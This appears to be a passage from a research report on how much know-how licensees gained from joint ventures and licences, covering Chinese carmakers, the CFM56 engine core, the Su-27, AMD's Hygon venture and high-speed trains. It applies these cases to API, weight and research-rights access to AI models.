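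This pattern appeared in the data but was weak. When a joint venture's car scored one standard deviation higher on some aspect of quality, the partner's own cars of the same type scored 0.098 standard deviations higher on it than other Chinese cars did. That is about 17% of the similarity between two cars of the same type from a single joint venture.

Bai and colleagues then estimated how much the partnerships had improved the partners' cars overall. In 2001 these cars had 498 defects per 100 vehicles, compared with an average of 179 for joint-venture cars over the whole period. Closing 9.8% of that gap would remove

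$$(498 - 179) \times 0.098 \approx 31$$

defects. The partners' cars actually improved by 375 defects, so the partnerships account for about 8.3% of the improvement. This calculation assumes that knowledge about overall quality passed between the companies at the same rate as knowledge about particular strengths.

Carmakers without foreign partners also caught up, as the number of defects per 100 vehicles shows:

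| Maker of the car | 2001–2003 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint ventures | 276 | 95 |
| Chinese partners, own brands | 485 | 123 |
| Chinese carmakers without foreign partners | 348 | 133 |

The 8.3% leaves out anything that joint ventures taught the whole industry, which might be much more. Workers who changed jobs probably carried some of that knowledge. Bai and colleagues used the LinkedIn profiles of about 53,000 workers to trace moves between companies. Of those who left a joint venture for a Chinese carmaker, 27.2% joined the venture's own partner, about three times the share that random moves would produce. The rest, nearly three quarters, took their experience to other Chinese carmakers.

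Workers moving between companies accounted for about 34% of the knowledge that passed to the partners, and shared parts suppliers for another 14%. These shares are rough because LinkedIn covers only some workers, and because companies that are already similar may exchange more staff. Formal sales of technology hardly mattered, as only 27 of 10,626 patent transfers and licences involving the car industry came from a joint venture.

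The partners also learned slowly. The similarity was strongest in joint ventures more than ten years old, and Bai and colleagues found no sign of it in ventures less than five years old. Partners in AI might learn faster because developers replace their models every few months. But a year or two into a licence, the licensee may have learned only a little of what it eventually will.

### Gains to local partners and outsiders

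Jiang, Keller and colleagues (2018), in *International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers*, studied all industries instead of one. They matched every international joint venture in China from 1998 to 2007 with company accounts and patent records. They compared changes in the Chinese partners after they formed a venture to changes in other firms over the same years.

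*The Spillover Effects of International Joint Ventures in China*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the joint ventures were about 30% more productive than Chinese firms that were not joint ventures. In their business outside the venture, the Chinese partners became 5% more productive and patented 0.8% more, so only a little of the ventures' advantage reached them. The foreign firms had no incentive to teach the partners, which were usually so large that any improvement was small in proportion.

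Foreign firms chose partners that were already larger, more productive and more innovative than most, so these partners might have pulled further ahead even without a venture. Jiang and colleagues adjusted for this, but only for differences that appear in their records. Productivity is also a less direct measure of knowledge transfer than car defects, because a joint venture can raise a firm's productivity through knowledge and lower it through competition.

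Firms outside the ventures gained too, especially a venture's suppliers and other firms in its industry. The gains to outsiders in the same industry grew after China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, when it dropped the joint-venture requirement for many industries. Jiang and colleagues suggest that foreign companies brought in better technology once they trusted the rules. If so, forcing a company to share may reduce how much others learn from it. But China changed its tariffs and its protection of intellectual property at the same time, so the cause is hard to isolate.

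Gains also varied with the partner's nationality. In the May 2018 version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues found that firms outside the ventures gained more from those with American firms than from those with firms from Japan, Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan. In a later version, they found that the Chinese partners gained most from ventures with American, German and British firms. A leading AI developer's know-how is probably worth more to a partner than a weaker developer's, though it also takes more skill to use.

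### What the recipient already knows

Companies with access to the same information can learn very different amounts from it. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They argued that it depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. A simple way to write the idea is

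$$K = M + \gamma(M)\,S,$$

where $K$ is the knowledge a firm gains, $M$ is what it learns from its own research, $S$ is the outside information it can reach, and $\gamma$ is the share it can absorb, which rises with $M$. Suppose that two licensees can each read 100 useful research results. One has an active research team and absorbs 60 of them, while the other has no such team and absorbs 10. Doubling the second licensee's access would bring it only to 20.

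A company's own research therefore produces results and also helps it understand other companies' results. According to AcaWiki's *Absorptive capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal tested this idea by relating firms' research spending, as a share of sales, to survey answers about opportunities in their fields. They found that firms may spend more on research when there is more outside knowledge to pick up. This evidence is indirect because research spending doesn't measure what a firm absorbs.

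If the theory is right, a cloud company that relies on a partnership instead of keeping its own AI team will learn much less from that partnership. This would help explain why Microsoft's research rights did not quickly lead to a competitive model.

The Chinese steel plants only partly fit this pattern. In 1957 fewer than 35% of technical staff in Chinese factories had any education beyond technical middle school, yet training produced large and lasting gains. Good teaching can apparently supply some of the missing background, although it took about three years. The carmakers don't fit neatly either. How much a Chinese partner learned depended on how many cars its joint venture had built, but not on how many the partner had already built itself. Production experience may be a poor substitute for research.

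### Owning the product without training

Recipients learned little from using or assembling a product when nobody explained how to make it. The first car joint ventures mostly assembled kits of imported parts, and Bai and colleagues report that little technology passed to the Chinese side. The Chinese government responded in 1994 by banning the kits and requiring research centres and local parts. The equipment-only steel plants also had blueprints, but a visitor to the Tangshan plant in the early 1960s, quoted by Giorcelli and Li, described workers "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking" and scrapping an enormous amount of steel.

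A partner that holds an AI model's weights without research rights or help from the developer's staff is in a similar position. The weights work from the first day, much as the furnaces did, but they will be obsolete within a year or two. The steel results suggest that such a partner would gain an advantage and then lose it unless it found another way to learn how to train models.

The main counterevidence comes from companies that had no formal access. Chinese carmakers without foreign partners came close to the joint ventures' quality, and the rivals in Mansfield's study generally understood a new product within about a year. But these companies already made similar products, and the carmakers could also hire people who had worked in joint ventures or buy from the same suppliers. Similarly, an established AI developer could learn far more from a rival's weights than a bank could.

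A licensee can also get help with AI research from the model itself, whereas a furnace could not advise a steelworker on how to build a better one. None of these studies could take this difference into account, so they may underestimate how much general expertise a customer can gain from use alone.

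## Four industrial licences and what the licensees could build afterwards

Records of single deals sometimes show which parts of a technology a licensor kept back and how, details that are lost in averages over hundreds of steel plants and carmakers. There are good accounts of four licences, for a jet engine, a fighter aircraft, a processor and high-speed trains. In each, the licensor handed over part of the technology and tried to keep the rest.

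### The CFM56 and its sealed core

In November 1971 General Electric (GE) and Snecma, a French state-owned engine maker, agreed to develop what became the CFM56, an engine for single-aisle airliners. The hardest part of a jet engine to make is the core, which compresses air, burns fuel in it and drives a turbine with the hot gas. GE planned to reuse the core of its F101, an engine for the US Air Force's B-1 bomber.

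The US government had spent about $100 million on the relevant part of that core, according to Flanigan's 1973 memo to President Nixon, *Revised Proposal for Export of the B–1 Bomber Engine to France*. The government refused GE an export licence in 1972. According to GE Aerospace's *'Bowled Over With A Feather'*, the treasury secretary's reason was that a foreign government would get critical technology that the US had funded, years before the engine entered service on the bomber.

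GE proposed a revised plan under which Snecma would learn much less. GE would delay the core's export until late 1974, take charge of fitting the engine together and run the most sensitive tests in the United States. The other main change was that GE would build the cores at home and supply them to Snecma as a "black box", with no detailed information about how to design or make them (Connor, 1976, *Approval of an International Jet Engine Cooperative Arrangement*, a White House file on a later engine deal).

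Nixon approved the plan in June 1973, on condition that France protect the technology and not seek new European tariffs on American aircraft. GE also offered the government $20,000 for each engine sold. Officials expected about $80 million in total, which implies some 4,000 engines.

According to Wikipedia, the early cores went into a locked room at Snecma's factory in France. Even Snecma's president could not enter the room, and GE's own employees attached the French-made front and rear sections there.

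The restriction suited GE. According to Connor's file, GE wanted investment and a secure position in the European market, expected no important technology from Snecma, and was "privately pleased" that the government had kept Snecma out of the core. A licensor that wants to withhold something from a partner may find a government ban on the transfer convenient.

Officials were less strict in 1976, when Pratt & Whitney asked to develop an engine with Britain's Rolls-Royce. They considered the two companies roughly equal, so President Ford let both work on the core. But NASA, which advised on the decision, wanted Pratt & Whitney to share finished designs and hardware without sharing its advanced design methodology or manufacturing know-how. A competent partner can use a finished design to check that its own parts will fit, but it needs the methodology to design the next core by itself.

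Snecma developed and built its sections of the CFM56 for the next two decades, while GE supplied the core. Around 1991 the National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Commercial Aircraft and Jet Engines* named three Western companies that designed and built engines for large commercial aircraft: GE, Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce. The report mentioned Snecma only as GE's partner.

This is weaker evidence that the black box worked than it looks. Snecma already made complete engines for French fighters, so it knew how to build a core, though not one as good as GE's. It also had little reason to compete with CFM International, the joint venture it half-owned. CFM's *Success Built On Commitment* calls the CFM56 family the most successful line of commercial jet engines ever developed.

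### The Su-27 and its engine

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia needed money and China wanted to replace its old fighters. China started buying complete Su-27s in 1992. It then negotiated a licence to build up to 200 more, according to The National Interest's *China’s Su-27 Flanker Is a Poor Copy of the Russian Original*.

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) reports that Russian experts taught Chinese workers and engineers to assemble the aircraft from imported materials and equipment, and to make some key materials themselves. But Russia sold China finished AL-31F engines, so the Chinese factory could fit them without knowing how to make them.

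In 2004, about eight years into the licence, China ended it and went on to produce the J-11B, its own version of the fighter with Chinese subsystems. It is unclear whether China had the right to do this. Wikipedia's *Shenyang J-11* says the aircraft violated the agreement, but also reports that a Russian official, Alexander Fomin, said China held licences for the aircraft and its components. Russia was still selling arms to China, so its officials may have preferred not to argue in public.

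The Chinese learned to build the airframe fairly quickly. In 2011 the National Defense University's *Buy, Build, or Steal* judged the J-11B roughly equal to the fourth-generation fighters of advanced air forces, but noted that the aircraft still relied on Russian engines.

China had tried to replace them with its own WS-10A. At one point this engine reportedly needed an overhaul after every 30 hours of flight, compared with 400 hours for the Russian one. According to The National Interest's *China Stole This Fighter From Russia*, the air force had to ground its J-11Bs and refit them with AL-31Fs. Analysts disagree about whether the WS-10A was an attempted copy of the AL-31F or a Chinese design that borrowed from a CFM56 acquired in the 1980s. If it borrowed from the CFM56, Chinese engineers still struggled for decades to make a reliable engine even though they had been able to take apart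 the kind of core that GE had kept closed to Snecma.

The Diplomat's *The Long Pole in the Tent* (2012) suggests why. China had made progress in metallurgy and manufacturing, but its remaining weak points were probably component and system design, integration, and management, which engineers can't learn by taking an engine apart.

Gilli and Gilli make the same argument about advanced weapons in general. In a modern jet engine, a variation of a tenth of a millimetre in the gap between a rotating part and its surroundings can matter. Engineers choose between designs and materials partly by judgement, and someone with thirty years' experience may recognise that one detail will be easier to manufacture without being able to say why. Even the country that developed such knowledge can lose it. In the 1990s and 2000s the United States repeatedly failed to remake Fogbank, a material in its own nuclear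 warheads, because it had few records of the process and almost all the experienced staff had left. Recovering the process took ten years and over $90 million.

China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, but the money didn't solve the engine problem quickly either. Reuters' *Not Top Gun Yet* (2016) found that China still fitted Russian engines to many of its warplanes and had just agreed to buy 24 Su-35s, an upgraded relative of the fighter it had copied. Three of the four J-20 stealth fighters that performed at a 2018 air show used Russian engines.

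Gilli and Gilli wrote when the Chinese engine programme was near its low point. Andrew Erickson (2011) had estimated that China would need another five to ten years before it could consistently mass-produce first-rate engines for a stealth fighter. By 2021 China was flying J-20s with Chinese engines, though not yet the more powerful ones it had designed for the aircraft. That was about 25 years after the Su-27 licence, and the airframe had taken less than half as long.

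### AMD's two companies in China

Most personal computers and servers run software written for x86, a set of processor instructions that Intel and AMD control through patents. In 2016 AMD was short of money and licensed a processor design to a joint venture with THATIC, a Chinese investment company whose owners include the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The deal was worth $293 million plus royalties.

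Cutress and Wilson (2020), in *Testing a Chinese x86 CPU*, explain how the partners divided the work between two linked companies:

| | HMC | Hygon |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's share | 51% | 30% |
| THATIC's share | 49% | 70% |
| Role | holds the licensed design and orders the chips | requests changes, packages and sells the chips |

HMC gave Hygon the chip's floorplan, which shows where each block of circuits sits. Hygon proposed changes, and AMD's engineers at HMC approved or rejected them. HMC then ordered the chips from the manufacturer GlobalFoundries and sold them to Hygon. AMD controlled HMC, which held the design, and the Chinese side controlled Hygon, which resold the processors.

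Hygon did not receive the register-transfer-level code (RTL), the detailed description of a processor's workings that serves as its source code. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Not Conducting Further Technology Transfers of x86 IP to China JV* (2019) initially reported that AMD had shared this code with the venture, then added AMD's correction that it had not. AMD said its partners could modify some parts of the design for the Chinese market, and people close to the deal said other parts were off limits.

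Cutress and Wilson tested two Hygon computers to find out what had changed. The processor cores had the same layout and memory caches as AMD's first-generation Zen design. In the feature that encrypts virtual machines, Hygon had replaced AMD's usual algorithms with three Chinese ones, SM2, SM3 and SM4. Many simple operations also ran at half the speed of AMD's, including one type of addition that Hygon's processor completed once per clock cycle instead of twice.

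Cutress and Wilson suspect that AMD slowed the design down to satisfy the US government, but they could not confirm this. CRN's *AMD Disputes WSJ Story Claiming Chinese Joint Ventures Sidestepped U.S. Regulations* reports AMD's statement that the licensed technology performed worse than AMD's own first server chips, which fits their suspicion. A licensor can limit the performance of the technology it licenses as well as the knowledge it shares.

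Hygon's first processors went on sale in 2018. In June 2019 the US government put THATIC and related companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. AMD could no longer help the venture, and HMC could no longer order chips from GlobalFoundries. AMD had already decided to license nothing newer than the first Zen design, and had collected most of the licence income. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement* puts that income at $286 million by March 2019, though Cutress and Wilson put the total at about $200 million.

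Hygon's project survived the ban, although AnandTech's *Hygon be Bygon* (2020) concluded that it was effectively dead. Hygon kept the design it had licensed, listed its shares in Shanghai in 2022 and has released several newer x86 processors. Outsiders can't tell how much of the newer designs is Hygon's own work. But a company with only floorplans would have found it very hard to develop new processors, so Hygon's engineers either learned more from AMD than AMD's public statements imply or worked out a great deal for themselves. Recruiting experienced chip designers from other companies would also have helped.

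### High-speed trains and the argument over who invented them

Before China licensed foreign trains, its engineers had already built their own, the China Star, which could reach 270 km/h. ChinaFile's *Railroaded into a Fast-Train Technology Trap* describes how Liu Zhijun, who became railways minister in 2003, abandoned the project and offered foreign companies access to the Chinese market in return for their technology.

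The Chinese government required foreign bidders in the 2004 tender to agree beforehand to transfer key technology to Chinese manufacturers, and the finished trains had to carry a Chinese brand. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese High-Speed Rail Leapfrog Development* adds that the foreign companies had to pass on later improvements. China eventually signed contracts with Alstom, Bombardier, Siemens and a Japanese group led by Kawasaki. Yoshiyuki Kasai, the chairman of one Japanese railway, said his company had stayed out because China wanted all of the technology for free.

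*International Technology Transfer and Domestic Innovation* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2016) describes a typical contract as having four parts. The foreign company worked with Chinese engineers to adapt a train to Chinese conditions, handed over blueprints, provided manufacturing instructions and trained staff. It did not share the principles behind the design or the data that supported them. Chinese engineers learned "the how but not the why" and had to reverse-engineer the trains to develop new versions.

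ITIF's *Heading Off Track* (2021), from an American think tank that strongly opposes China's industrial policy, reports that under its contract Kawasaki supplied three finished trains and six as kits, then helped its partner, CSR Sifang, build 51 more in China. Kawasaki also trained dozens of Sifang's engineers in Japan, and some of them later helped set up Sifang's factory.

Some suppliers kept more of their know-how. The German company Knorr-Bremse made critical brake parts in a wholly owned factory in Suzhou, so it could sell to Chinese train makers without teaching anyone how to make them. It supplied 80% of the brakes on China's high-speed trains. Kawasaki instead relied on its contract, which it said restricted use of the technology to China.

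By 2010 Sifang was building more than two trains a week. That year it introduced the faster CRH380A, which its engineers called their own design. Luo Bin, a senior Sifang engineer, said the company had "digested" Kawasaki's technology within two years and that its latest train had nothing to do with Japan's Shinkansen. Kawasaki disputed this. Some of its executives said most of the trains were almost identical to the original apart from their paint, interiors and a stronger propulsion system.

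Everyone who gave an opinion had an interest in the answer. Kawasaki feared a cheaper competitor, and Sifang wanted to export. Liu Youmei, who had led the abandoned China Star project, said Chinese companies had gained some rights but that "we don't understand the core technology". Zhou Yimin, a former official in the ministry's high-speed department, is a more useful witness because he contradicted the ministry's claims. He said in 2011 that the essential technology was foreign and that the new trains ran faster by using up the safety margins of the original designs. But he spoke at an awkward time for the ministry, just after its minister had lost his job over corruption charges.

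In June 2011, China announced 21 international patent applications based on Kawasaki's technology. A company may not patent technology it received from someone else, but it may patent an improvement to it. Even if the applications cover new Chinese inventions, the trains that use them could still depend on an older Japanese design.

Lin and colleagues' patent data suggest that the inventions were real but mostly modest. After 2004, patent applications in the relevant technologies rose 42% more than expected in the cities that received those technologies. The increase was 38% for utility models, which are patents for smaller practical improvements, and 27% for full inventions. It was still about 20% without the receiving companies and their suppliers, so knowledge was also spreading beyond them, probably through universities that worked with the train makers. But patent counts are a weak measure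 of quality, and the government was pressing these companies to produce inventions of their own.

Later products are better evidence. China had not exported a competitive high-speed passenger train by 2012, but in 2023 Indonesia opened a line between Jakarta and Bandung with Chinese trains that run at 350 km/h. Whatever Sifang understood in 2010, it was designing and exporting complete trains within twenty years of the licence. In 2021 ITIF still considered CRRC, which now owns Sifang, less innovative than its European and Japanese competitors. That may be right, but a licensee can win customers from its licensors even if it is less innovative than they are.

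### Matching the licences to access to AI

The table pairs each licence with the closest level of access to an AI model and shows what the licensee could make. The Su-27 has two rows because Russia treated the airframe and the engine differently.

| Licence | Closest AI access | After about 5 years | After about 10 years | After about 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFM56 core, 1973 | API | its own sections, no core | its own sections, no core | no large civil engine of its own |
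| Su-27 engine, mid-1990s | API | no comparable engine | an unreliable engine | its own engine on some aircraft |
| Su-27 airframe, mid-1990s | weights, with some training | aircraft from Russian parts | its own version | its own versions |
| AMD's Zen, 2016 | weights, with limited changes | altered Zen processors | newer processors, origin unclear | not yet known |
| High-speed trains, 2004 | part of research rights | licensed trains | faster trains, origin disputed | complete trains for export |

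Much like an API customer, Snecma could use the core and measure its performance but could not look inside. The Chinese air force could dismantle its Russian engines, so its case is an imperfect match for API access.

A finished design corresponds to a model's weights. Hygon could sell AMD's processor and ask for certain changes, but it lacked the description that AMD's engineers had used to produce the design. Customers who license Microsoft's MAI weights are in a similar position, because the licensor again controls which changes are possible.

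The train contracts come closest to research rights because they included methods and training. Microsoft's research rights at OpenAI go further, since they cover "the why" as well as "the how". The design principles that Siemens and Kawasaki withheld, and the core methodology that NASA wanted Pratt & Whitney to keep, are the engineering counterparts of the methods those rights cover.

The table supports the view that training matters more than possession. The licensees who received instruction built their own trains and airframes within about ten years, while building a domestic engine took more than twenty where the engine had arrived finished. But engines are also harder to make than airframes, and China's government gave its companies vast orders and subsidies that few AI licensees could expect. Hygon also fits this view poorly, because it survived despite getting little training that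 outsiders know of.

### Where the comparison fails

The largest difference is that an API customer can cheaply train a substitute on a model's answers, whereas Snecma could not use the thrust from GE's core to make another core. Keeping the core sealed protected GE's technology for decades, but keeping a model sealed protects an AI developer much less. Every answer leaks part of the model's capability, although most of the know-how stays hidden.

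Capability also leaks more easily when the product itself can be copied. Chinese engineers had working Su-27 engines but could not reproduce them, because each new engine needed the right alloys, machines and skilled workers. Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them in minutes, and the copy works exactly as well as the original. A licensee who breaches the contract, or a thief who breaks into the licensee's data centre, therefore gets the complete model straight away.

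But because a model is easy to copy, licensing it can leak less know-how. Kawasaki had to teach Sifang because blueprints alone would not have produced safe trains. OpenAI could install a working model in a partner's data centre without teaching the partner anything about training. The partner would then have less need to learn how the model was trained, and fewer chances to ask.

In both settings, equipment limits what a licensee can do with knowledge. Gilli and Gilli recount how Soviet spies obtained information about manufacturing the quiet propellers of American submarines. The information was of little use because Soviet milling machines were not precise enough to make them. An AI company that learns a rival's training recipe but can't get enough processors has much the same problem.

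The short life of AI methods makes AI leak less of lasting value. The National Academies' report notes that a commercial aircraft may stay in service for 20 to 35 years, so an engine maker can spend a decade learning a method and still profit from it. Suppose that a licensee takes $L$ months to master a method that stays useful for $T$ months after the licensor hands it over. It can then use the method for

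$$1 - \frac{L}{T}$$

of the method's useful life. A train maker that needs three years to master a design with a life of 20 years has the benefit of it for 85% of that time. An AI company that needs a year to master a method with a life of 18 months has it for only a third. (The lifetimes here are illustrative, but China's railways ministry did claim to have mastered its trains in about three years.)

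AMD's licence shows how quickly a licensee can fall behind in a fast-moving industry. Hygon began selling processors based on the first Zen design in 2018, and AMD released its second-generation design the following year. A partner that receives the weights of one AI model would fall behind at least as fast. Continuing access helps a licensee keep up, which is why China's government demanded later improvements to its trains and why American officials insisted on approving new technology in advanced versions of Pratt & Whitney's engine. Microsoft's research rights have the same advantage while they last, because they cover new methods as OpenAI develops them.
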